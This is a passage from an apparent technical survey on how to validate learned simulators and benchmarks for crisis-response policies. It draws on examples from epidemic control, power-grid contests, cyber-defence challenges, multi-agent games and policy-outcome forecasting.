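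In their study of England, Iannucci and colleagues are clearer about where their simulated outcomes come from. They used an epidemic model fitted to the whole series of intensive-care counts. To check the model, they ran it with the government's actual interventions, and average simulated occupancy followed the real counts closely. But they had estimated the infection rates from those same counts. A stricter back-test would have been to fit the model to data up to December 2020 and predict the January wave.

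Even that test would not have examined the model's assumption that each of four levels of restriction has a single infection rate throughout the period. The Alpha variant, which spread faster than earlier ones, became dominant in England during that winter. The model can account for the faster spread only by changing its estimate of how well restrictions worked, and this estimate then determines the results of the learned policies.

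The learned policies start in August 2020 with infection rates sensibly estimated from earlier data, but Iannucci and colleagues set the incubation and recovery rates using data that run past the start date. The algorithm also takes the full series of daily vaccinations as an input, so its 100-day plans may reflect a vaccination programme whose timing officials could not have known in the autumn of 2020.

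The reward formula gives the learned policies a further advantage. It deducts 1 point a day for each occupied intensive-care bed. For each day of full lockdown, it deducts 800 points multiplied by the number of consecutive days so far and by a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At the lowest weight, the total penalty for a 90-day lockdown is 655,200 points. For three 30-day lockdowns separated by breaks at a lower level, it is 223,200 points, plus any penalty for the breaks. A learned policy can exploit this difference, but the government had no reason to, because it was not trying to minimise these penalties. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their results benefit from the chosen reward, and they used the three weights partly to check how much it mattered. Their suggestion to impose and relax restrictions slightly earlier seems plausible, but the size of the reduction in intensive-care use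 depends on the model.

### Fair comparators

A government's record is a poor comparator on its own because it differs from a simulated policy in so many ways. Suppose a simulator of the town's hospital is slightly optimistic. The real epidemic used 100 units of hospital care, but when the developer replays the council's decisions in the simulator, the total is only 90. The learned policy uses 81 units in the same simulator. These invented figures assume that the policies in the middle two rows restrict people about as much as the learned policy does:

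| Comparator | Hospital care used | Apparent reduction by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| The real record | 100 | 19% |
| The council's decisions, replayed in the simulator | 90 | 10% |
| A tuned threshold rule in the simulator | 84 | 4% |
| No action in the simulator | 240 | 66% |

Almost half of the 19% comes from comparing a simulated result with a real one. A simple rule would also give most of the remaining 10%, and a council could explain that rule to residents and apply it without a computer.

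If taking no action scores best, the reward formula probably gives too little weight to health. If permanent lockdown scores best, the formula probably gives too little weight to the harm that restrictions cause. A large reduction compared with no action is weak evidence of the value of learning, because almost any sensible plan would achieve one.

The threshold rule should be tuned as carefully as the learned policy. If a developer spends a week adjusting a neural network but guesses the thresholds, the comparison measures the difference in effort. Both methods should have the same data, reward formula and computing time. Iannucci and colleagues gave their two methods equal computing time. The learned policy earned a clearly higher total reward at the two higher weights on restrictions, and about the same at the lowest. The threshold rule's results also varied more between repetitions, partly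 because its search method tried the full grid of thresholds only at the first decision and then looked near the previous best. They also tested a policy that chose at random, which did badly, but beating random choices is a low standard.

The hardest comparator to build is a decision-maker who has only the information available at the time. For each test date, the developer should give the policy the case counts as officials first published them, without later corrections. Parameters such as the recovery rate and the effect of vaccines should come from studies available by that date. If officials could not have closed the borders within a week, the policy should not be able to either.

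The developer can also score both the learned policy and the government's decisions under several reward formulas, including one based on the aims the government announced during the crisis. If the learned policy scores higher only under the formula it was trained on, the result reflects different priorities as much as different skill.

### Predicting a score and ranking policies

A simulator can give every policy the wrong score and still rank the policies correctly. That ranking may be enough for a council choosing between two plans, but a council deciding how many hospital beds to prepare also needs the predicted numbers to be accurate.

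Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of policies:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the simulator's order is entirely right and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Because tau counts every mistake equally, researchers in robotics also use the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the most serious mistake involving that policy, measured by the difference in real scores between the two policies in the wrong order. It then averages these over all N policies:

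mean maximum rank violation = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs i and j that the simulator puts in the wrong order

Rᵢ is the real score of policy i, and a policy with no mistakes counts as 0. In this invented example, each of two simulators gets one pair out of ten wrong:

| Policy | Real score | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 66 |
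| C | 48 | 55 | 49 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 33 |
| E | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.8 | 8.0 |

Simulators X and Y have the same tau. X swaps B and C, which are almost equally good, but Y swaps A and B, so a council that trusted Y would choose B and lose 20 points.

With more policies, a simulator can choose an even worse policy despite a high correlation. Among 45 policies there are 990 pairs. If a simulator put the worst policy first but ranked the other 44 perfectly, it would get only 44 pairs wrong, and tau would be 0.91. A policy that exploits the simulator's errors could cause this kind of mistake. Developers should therefore also report top-1 regret, which is how much worse the simulator's top choice is than the truly best policy.

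Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out when an inaccurate model ranks correctly. Let e(π) be the real return of policy π minus its simulated return. For two policies π and μ,

real lead of π over μ = simulated lead + e(π) − e(μ)

If the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both policies, the errors cancel and the simulated lead of one policy over the other is exact. The ranking can be wrong only if the errors differ by at least as much as that lead.

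The errors are most likely to cancel when the two policies lead to similar situations. Ariq and Ahmad split the simulator's one-step error into a part common to both policies and a part specific to each. With δ as the discount on the future, the error in the lead is at most

(specific error of π + specific error of μ + range of the common error × difference in situations visited) / (1 − δ)

The last term uses total variation, which is 0 if the policies visit the same situations equally often and 1 if they have none in common. Suppose the discount is 0.95, the simulator overstates each week's reward by between 0.3 and 0.7 points, and each policy adds its own error of at most 0.02 points. A policy's score could then be more than 14 points too high. But if two policies differ in 10% of the situations they visit, the error in one's lead over the other is at most (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.05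 = 1.6 points. If they differ in 80%, the limit rises to 7.2 points. A simulator may therefore be good enough to compare two similar sets of thresholds, yet unreliable for comparing either of them with a year of no restrictions.

Ariq and Ahmad tested these ideas on two simulated robots, a runner and a walker, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. They trained 45 policies for each robot and ranked them in a learned world model. Tau between the model's ranking and the simulator's was 0.96 for the runner and 0.80 for the walker. For the walker, the model misordered 4.4% of pairs from the same training run and 19.1% of pairs trained from different random seeds. This fits the theory that the model's errors cancel better between related policies, but the runner did not show this effect.

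When the pool of candidate policies grew from 8 to 32, top-1 regret for the walker rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale, as the optimiser's curse would predict. For the runner, regret was tiny and became smaller. The pools overlapped heavily, so these figures amount to one result per robot.

In another test, Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each robot and trained them a little further inside the world model. Their returns in the physics simulator fell by an average of 22 points for the runner and 29 for the walker, while the world model predicted much smaller falls. One policy's return dropped from 329 to 150, while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373. Ranking existing policies correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate for policies a developer then optimises in it. A simulator that correctly ranks five emergency plans from past epidemics could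 still give wrong predictions for a sixth plan that was optimised in it.

A developer could correct the ranking with a few real trials, but a few may not be enough. With 64 test episodes in the physics simulator, Ariq and Ahmad's cautious method could certify the best policy in 13.2% of decisions for the runner and in none for the walker. No government will have that many real epidemics in which to test its candidate policies.

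Some studies report a different statistic, the ordinary correlation r, which measures how close the points are to a straight line. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a world model that generates video of what a robot's cameras would see after each action. They report a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in their model and those in another simulator, LIBERO. That is a strong correlation, but points close to any rising straight line give a high r. If three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of trials in the reference and in 15%, 30% and 45% in the world model, r is exactly 1, even though the world model understates the best policy's success rate by 35 points. A developer who required a 60% success rate would wrongly reject that policy. A scatter plot of the two sets of scores, or the slope of the line, would show the problem.

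LIBERO is also a physics simulator, so the 0.99 measures agreement between two simulators. Testing whether either simulator predicts success on a physical robot requires trials on that robot.

### Forecasts checked after a real deployment

To get direct evidence about a simulator's predictions for a new policy, researchers have to deploy the policy and wait for the results. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) draws on two completed deployments of new policies for ordering stock at a large retailer. The first covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the second about 100,000 products for three months.

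The retailer needed to forecast how much stock would arrive at its warehouses. Past arrivals were a questionable guide because they reflected earlier ordering policies. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each new policy in a simulator under many possible conditions and trained a forecasting model on the results. They trained a second model with the same design on real data from before the deployment. The table gives the average percentage error of each when compared with the stock that arrived:

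| Weeks ahead | First deployment, trained on simulation | First deployment, trained on past data | Second deployment, trained on simulation | Second deployment, trained on past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| 4–10 | 14.8 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 25.2 |

The forecasts trained on simulation were better in every row. In the first deployment, most of the differences were smaller than the margins of error, which were about 3 points either way. In the second, forecast error fell by roughly half or more. Wang and colleagues think the gain was larger there because the new policy differed more from the old ones, which is also when past data should be least useful.

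For individual products, the simulator matched real inventory and sales well but orders and arrivals poorly. It was more accurate for products that had actually used the new policy than for those that had stayed on the old one. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the second group's real results came from other decisions, but it is still a reason to validate a simulator under the policy it will be used to judge. After the first four weeks, Wang and colleagues began correcting the forecasts with the real results so far. The largest improvement cut the error from 9.4% to 6.9%, though not every forecast improved.

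Stock control is an easier case than an epidemic because a retailer's orders have little effect on what customers want, so the simulator can replay real demand. It can't replay real infections, because they depend directly on the interventions. Even for the retailer, the assumption was only roughly true. Wang and colleagues could check it because the first deployment assigned products to the new policy at random, and they found small differences in demand and suppliers' delivery times between those products and the rest.

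The study also tests forecasts of what would happen under a policy, but does not show whether another policy would have done better. Still, few crisis policies have had even this much checking, and the Omicron result from Memon and colleagues had none. A health ministry could start in a similar way by publishing a simulator's forecast before a new rule takes effect and comparing it with what happens.

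### Accrediting a simulator for a stated use

Engineers who use simulations for safety decisions have a formal procedure for deciding when to trust one. It has three parts:

- Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. In the town, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people should always add up to 100,000.
- Validation checks how well the results match the real world for the intended use. Back-tests belong here.
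- Accreditation is a decision by a responsible body that the simulator is acceptable for one stated purpose.

Oefinger and colleagues explain that, under the procedure, a simulator needs to be only realistic enough for its stated purpose. A simulator that ranks similar thresholds correctly might be accurate enough for choosing between them but not for planning the number of beds.

Oefinger and colleagues argue that existing procedures do not fit world models that generate new futures from data. These procedures assume that engineers built the simulator from parts they can check against physics or measurements. With a learned simulator, the thing that judges the policy is itself untested. They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the one before it. The third column applies their levels to the town:

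| Level | Evidence required | Example for the town's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The output looks realistic | Simulated case curves resemble real ones |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different results | A lockdown and no restrictions produce different curves |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within a declared range and time limit, and the simulator refuses cases outside it | Back-tests succeed up to eight weeks ahead, and the simulator gives no score for an untried second lockdown |
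| L3 | Developers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Past hospital failures help to trace a wrong forecast to its source |
| L4 | Simulated success predicts real success within the declared range | Rules that did better in the simulator also did better in real outbreaks |

The idea of a declared range comes from international standards for road vehicles, published in 2022 and 2023. They require developers to state the conditions a system can handle and to treat anything beyond them as a hazard. A learned simulator's range depends on its training data, so developers have to estimate where the range ends.

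Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two world models that generate video of driving, Vista and Epona. Vista's video was closer to real footage on the standard measure of visual quality. But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in only 33%, where chance would give 12.5%. Epona also stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 3.2 seconds on average, twice as long as Vista. So Vista was the worse choice for testing a driver, even though its video looked more realistic. A language-model simulation of a crisis could fail in the same way if it writes convincing news reports but gets the public's reaction wrong.

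Two models are a small sample, and the tests stopped partway through L2. Oefinger and colleagues present the levels as a first proposal and have not shown that they are sufficient or in the right order. L4 will be especially hard to reach for crises because it requires known results from several policies used in real events. Regions that responded differently to the same epidemic could provide some of this evidence, if the developer can account for other differences between them.

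An accreditation for the town could still be useful well below L4 if it is narrow. It might let the council use the simulator to compare thresholds for a first lockdown, up to eight weeks ahead, for respiratory viruses whose unrestricted infection rate is between 1.2 and 1.8. It would exclude second lockdowns and forecasts of bed numbers, and would lapse if a new variant pushed the infection rate above 1.8.

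## Benchmarks whose test crises the developer does not control

A developer who runs every test described so far still chooses the held-out crises, the second simulator and the limits on the adversary, and decides which results to publish. An outside benchmark, meaning a shared set of test scenarios with a fixed scoring rule, can take these choices away from the developer. How independent it is depends on five things:

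- who writes the test scenarios
- who runs the policy on them
- whether the scenarios stay hidden
- how often a team may submit
- whether the test uses the same simulator as training.

If a benchmark's organisers write the test scenarios but publish them, developers can train on them. If the organisers keep the scenarios secret but generate them with the simulator they released for training, a policy that exploits an error in that simulator will also score well in the test.

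### How a hidden test becomes training data

Suppose organisers test policies for the town on 12 hidden epidemics, one starting in each month. A developer has five sets of thresholds, each with a 50% chance of preventing the hospital from overflowing in any given epidemic. The developer submits all five, and the organisers report the months in which each set failed.

The developer's sixth submission checks the calendar and uses a set of thresholds that worked for that month. It fails only in months when all five earlier sets failed, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. On average it succeeds in 12 × 31/32 = 11.6 of the 12 hidden epidemics, but would succeed in only 6 of 12 new ones.

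| What the organisers report | What the developer does | Submissions | Average successes on the hidden test | Average successes on 12 new epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | Submits one set | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total score | Keeps the best of the five sets | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Total score | Changes the thresholds for one month at a time | 49 | 11.6 | 6 |
| Result for each month | Combines the five sets | 6 | 11.6 | 6 |

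Reporting only the total slows the developer down but doesn't prevent the problem. After one starting submission, the developer can try the other four sets in each of the 12 months with 48 more submissions. A limit of five submissions would rule this out. Organisers can also report a new score only when it improves by several points, which hides the effect of changing a single month.

The most reliable protection is to calculate the final score once, on scenarios that have never produced feedback. Organisers of a yearly contest also need new scenarios each time, because teams learn about the old ones. Changing the scenarios makes results from different years hard to compare. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for power-grid control, reports this difficulty with an earlier series of contests that each used different data. Organisers can reduce the problem by rerunning a few old policies on every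 new set.

### Hidden weeks on a power grid

The contests that RL2Grid refers to, called Learning to Run a Power Network, took place every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). A policy controls a simulated electricity grid, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections at substations, and has to prevent overloads from spreading into a blackout. In the first contest, teams could test their policies on unseen scenarios during the contest, and the organisers then used ten new secret scenarios for the final assessment (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019).

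*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the larger contest held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. It attracted more than 300 participants, and 64 teams appeared on the leaderboard. Teams trained their policies on data supplied by the organisers, then submitted code for the organisers to run. The final test had 24 hidden weeks, two from each month. A policy scored 0 if it did as well as one that never acted, and 80 if it got through the week without a blackout. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and no team earned any.

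During the feedback phase, teams made more than 2,700 submissions, or about 42 for each team on the leaderboard, and could see how long their policy survived in each hidden scenario. As in the town example, this was enough feedback to fit a policy to the test. The organisers then calculated the final scores on a second hidden set drawn from the same distribution. The best teams kept similar scores and the same order, except for one team that lost 10 points. Marot and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which would have gone unnoticed without the second set.

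The contest had two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. An earlier contest in 2020 had used the same grid without the opponent, so Marot and colleagues could compare policies under both conditions:

| Policy | Opponent available in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei, second | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
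| Third-placed team | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Baidu, from the earlier contest | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |

The policy from the earlier contest scored two-thirds lower with the opponent than without it. The newer policies did better in both conditions, though some of the improvement may come from further months of development rather than from training with the opponent. Even among the newer policies, the one that scored highest without the opponent came third with it.

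The final weeks were hidden from the teams, but the opponent's behaviour was not. The results therefore show that teams could prepare for a known kind of attack, which is easier than coping with an unknown one. The organisers of the 2021 contest wanted an opponent that policies could not learn to predict. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that, to keep the test fair, every team faced attacks at the same times and of the same length, although not always on the same lines.

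The second track varied the share of renewable energy. Teams trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewables and were not told the shares used in the test. At 17% and 22%, every scenario was completed by at least one policy. The seven scenarios that no policy completed all had shares of 27% or 32%, and 32% is just outside the training range. But Marot and colleagues judge that three of the seven were impossible, because the grid was already badly overloaded when the policy took control.

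Training and testing used the same simulator, Grid2Op. The policies could also use it during the test to preview the effect of an action, and the ten best teams in each track all did. Real grid operators also check their actions in simulators, but those simulators can mispredict what the real grid will do. In the contest, the same physical model produced both the preview and the outcome, so the scores can't measure how much errors in the preview would worsen a policy's performance.

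Later contests kept the simulator but added more renewable energy, batteries, and a requirement to warn operators of dangerous situations in time (*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Since the last contest in 2023, researchers have built standing benchmarks from the contest material, including RL2Grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to several policies that control a grid together.

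### Known attackers on a computer network

In the CAGE challenges, which researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group help to run, a policy defends a simulated computer network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge. Teams submitted 18 policies, and the organisers could evaluate 16. Each policy faced three scripted attackers in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length. One attacker knew the network and took the shortest route to its main server, another explored the network step by step, and the third did nothing.

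The organisers ran the final test, but teams already had the three attackers and the network. Several teams trained a separate defender for each attacker, plus a selector to identify which attacker was present. This is a good way to win the contest but may help little against a new attacker.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested this with their own six entries, one of which had come second. They made three altered networks. In the first two, they swapped the names and software of some computers but kept the network's overall shape. In the third, they gave the attacker extra routes. All scores are losses, so 0 is a perfect defence:

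| Policy | Place in the contest | Original network | Four user computers swapped | Two servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of many policies | 2nd | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| Policy trained in stages | 8th | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| Single tuned policy | 10th | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |

The second-placed policy lost about three times as much after either swap and fell behind both lower-placed policies. A simple rule and a defender that did nothing both scored within a few percentage points of their original results, so the altered networks were not much harder in themselves. The learned policies had memorised what each numbered input meant for a particular computer. Wolk and colleagues consider such swaps unlikely in practice, since defenders usually know some facts about each computer. They think unknown extra routes are more realistic, and those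 lowered the policies' performance much less.

They also changed the exploring attacker so that it sometimes wasted a turn on a computer it already controlled. This made it weaker against a defender that did nothing, whose loss fell from 972 to 794. However, five of the six learned policies did worse, and the loss of the second-placed one rose from 19 to 27. The new attacker also tried to retake computers it had lost, which had never happened in their training.

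The fourth challenge, the latest according to Nyberg and colleagues, uses a larger network and a team of defenders. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited it in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They reran two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and reproduced their reported scores of about −194 and −130. When they made the scripted attacker move faster and concentrate on doing damage, both defenders lost about six times as much, though H-MARL Expert still did better than KEEP.

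The audit also found that the organisers' scoring script fixes the random events in the network but not the policy's random choices. As a result, KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two leaderboard entries were only 4.65 points apart, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The simulator also deducts a point each time a defender orders a computer to be restored, even when the defender is busy with an earlier action and the simulator ignores the order. The published reward tables omit this penalty. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check for whether it was busy, its loss grew by 146 points, although the actions carried out on the network were the same. The penalty also accounts for 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders under the standard attacker. Having outsiders control a benchmark therefore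 doesn't guarantee that the score measures good defence. Organisers should publish the complete reward formula and enough detail from each run for others to recalculate the score.

### Unfamiliar partners

Other people also change how a crisis develops, and they may not behave like the partners a policy trained with. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that the AI company DeepMind released in 2021, tests how policies perform with unfamiliar partners. Policies first learn a game together, such as one in which players share a resource that they can exhaust. Each policy then plays the same game with partners that the designers trained separately. This can reveal, for example, that a group of policies learned a way of taking turns that works only within that group.

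The test partners come with the software, so the test depends on developers choosing not to train against them. The Concordia contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, applied the idea to language-model agents in written social situations such as bargaining, and scored them in situations the organisers had held back. A language model also narrates what happens in Concordia, so the earlier concerns about one model playing several roles apply here.

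For the town, a similar test would keep the virus the same but replace the neighbouring councils. A policy trained only beside councils that closed schools when it did might fail beside a council that kept them open.

### Predictions checked against real decisions

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) takes its outcomes from the public record instead of a simulator. It covers laws, regulations and other official measures on AI. For each measure, a model receives information from before the decision and predicts whether the measure will be adopted, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. Models can learn from measures dated before 2024 and are tested on later ones. People used cited evidence to label 679 cases, and the main results use only cases with human labels or officially recorded outcomes.

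To score predictions of whether a measure will be adopted, Le and colleagues average a model's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones, so always guessing "adopted" scores 0.5. A model scored 0.80 when given only the measure and 0.89 when also given earlier events. Predicting from the measure's jurisdiction alone scored 0.86, so most of the apparent skill may come from knowing which governments tend to pass measures.

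Without extra training, a single language model that considered all the affected groups together scored 0.77 out of 1 for help and harm. The score fell to 0.65 when a separate agent represented each group, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised it only to 0.70. A simulator built from many language-model agents can therefore be less accurate than a single model's forecast, even if it looks more realistic.

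Le and colleagues use a main model whose training data end in September 2021, which reduces the risk that it has read about the outcomes. But a measure counts as failed only after the legislature's term ends, and they found just three failures recent enough to avoid this problem, too few for a clean test of adoption. They have therefore recorded 68 predictions about undecided measures, whose outcomes nobody can yet tune a model to. The predictions will be checked after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

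However, predicting reactions is not enough to choose a good action. Suppose a government facing a bank run can either guarantee deposits or close the bank for two days, and a model correctly predicts that both options would help depositors and harm taxpayers. To choose between them, the government also needs to know how large each effect is and decide how much weight to give each group. The record also doesn't include what would have happened under the rejected option, and a crisis policy has to make a series of such choices.

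GPS-Bench is therefore better suited to checking the simulated actors in a crisis simulator than to scoring a policy. If simulated banks and ministries often react in the opposite direction to real ones, a policy's score in that simulator is little evidence of how it would perform in a real crisis.

### What a test of a new crisis type would need

| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Simulator | Control of the test |
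|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Run a Power Network, 2020 | Weeks of grid data, line failures and energy mixes, mostly within the training range | Same as in training | Organisers write and run it; the final weeks are hidden |
| CAGE 2 and 4 | Random events; the network and attackers are known | Same as in training | Organisers write it; developers have the attackers |
| Melting Pot and Concordia | Partners and, in Concordia, situations | Same game or software | Partners are public in Melting Pot; Concordia's contest held situations back |
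| GPS-Bench | Later policy measures | None; the public record supplies the outcomes | Researchers label past outcomes; nobody controls future ones |

None of these benchmarks holds out a whole type of crisis for testing. A grid policy is tested on another grid problem, and a network defender on another intrusion. Concordia changes the social situation, but not to a crisis with different physical or financial causes. GPS-Bench separates its measures by date rather than by what drives them. None of the three benchmarks that use simulators tests a policy in a simulator built independently of the one used for training.

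A benchmark that filled this gap would give developers a few crisis types for training and keep others sealed. Outside teams would build the sealed simulators without reusing code from the training ones. All the crises would use the same format for reports and decisions. Before the contest, specialists would check that each crisis has a solution, and the organisers would score a simple rule as a baseline.

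The organisers would have to run each policy on their own computers. If a policy sent every report to a language model on a company's servers, the company would receive the sealed crises during the first test, and those crises could end up in the training data of its next model. Each team would get one final score and no earlier feedback on the sealed crisis types.

Sealed types would also run out, because once the organisers publish the results for a bank run, the next year's teams will prepare for bank runs. With 12 sealed types, used three a year, the contest could last four years, but three types are too few for a precise average in any one year. If the organisers kept a frozen copy of each first-year policy and ran it on each year's types, they would have its results on all 12 by the end. They could then release the used types for training and compare later policies with the frozen ones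 on the same crises.
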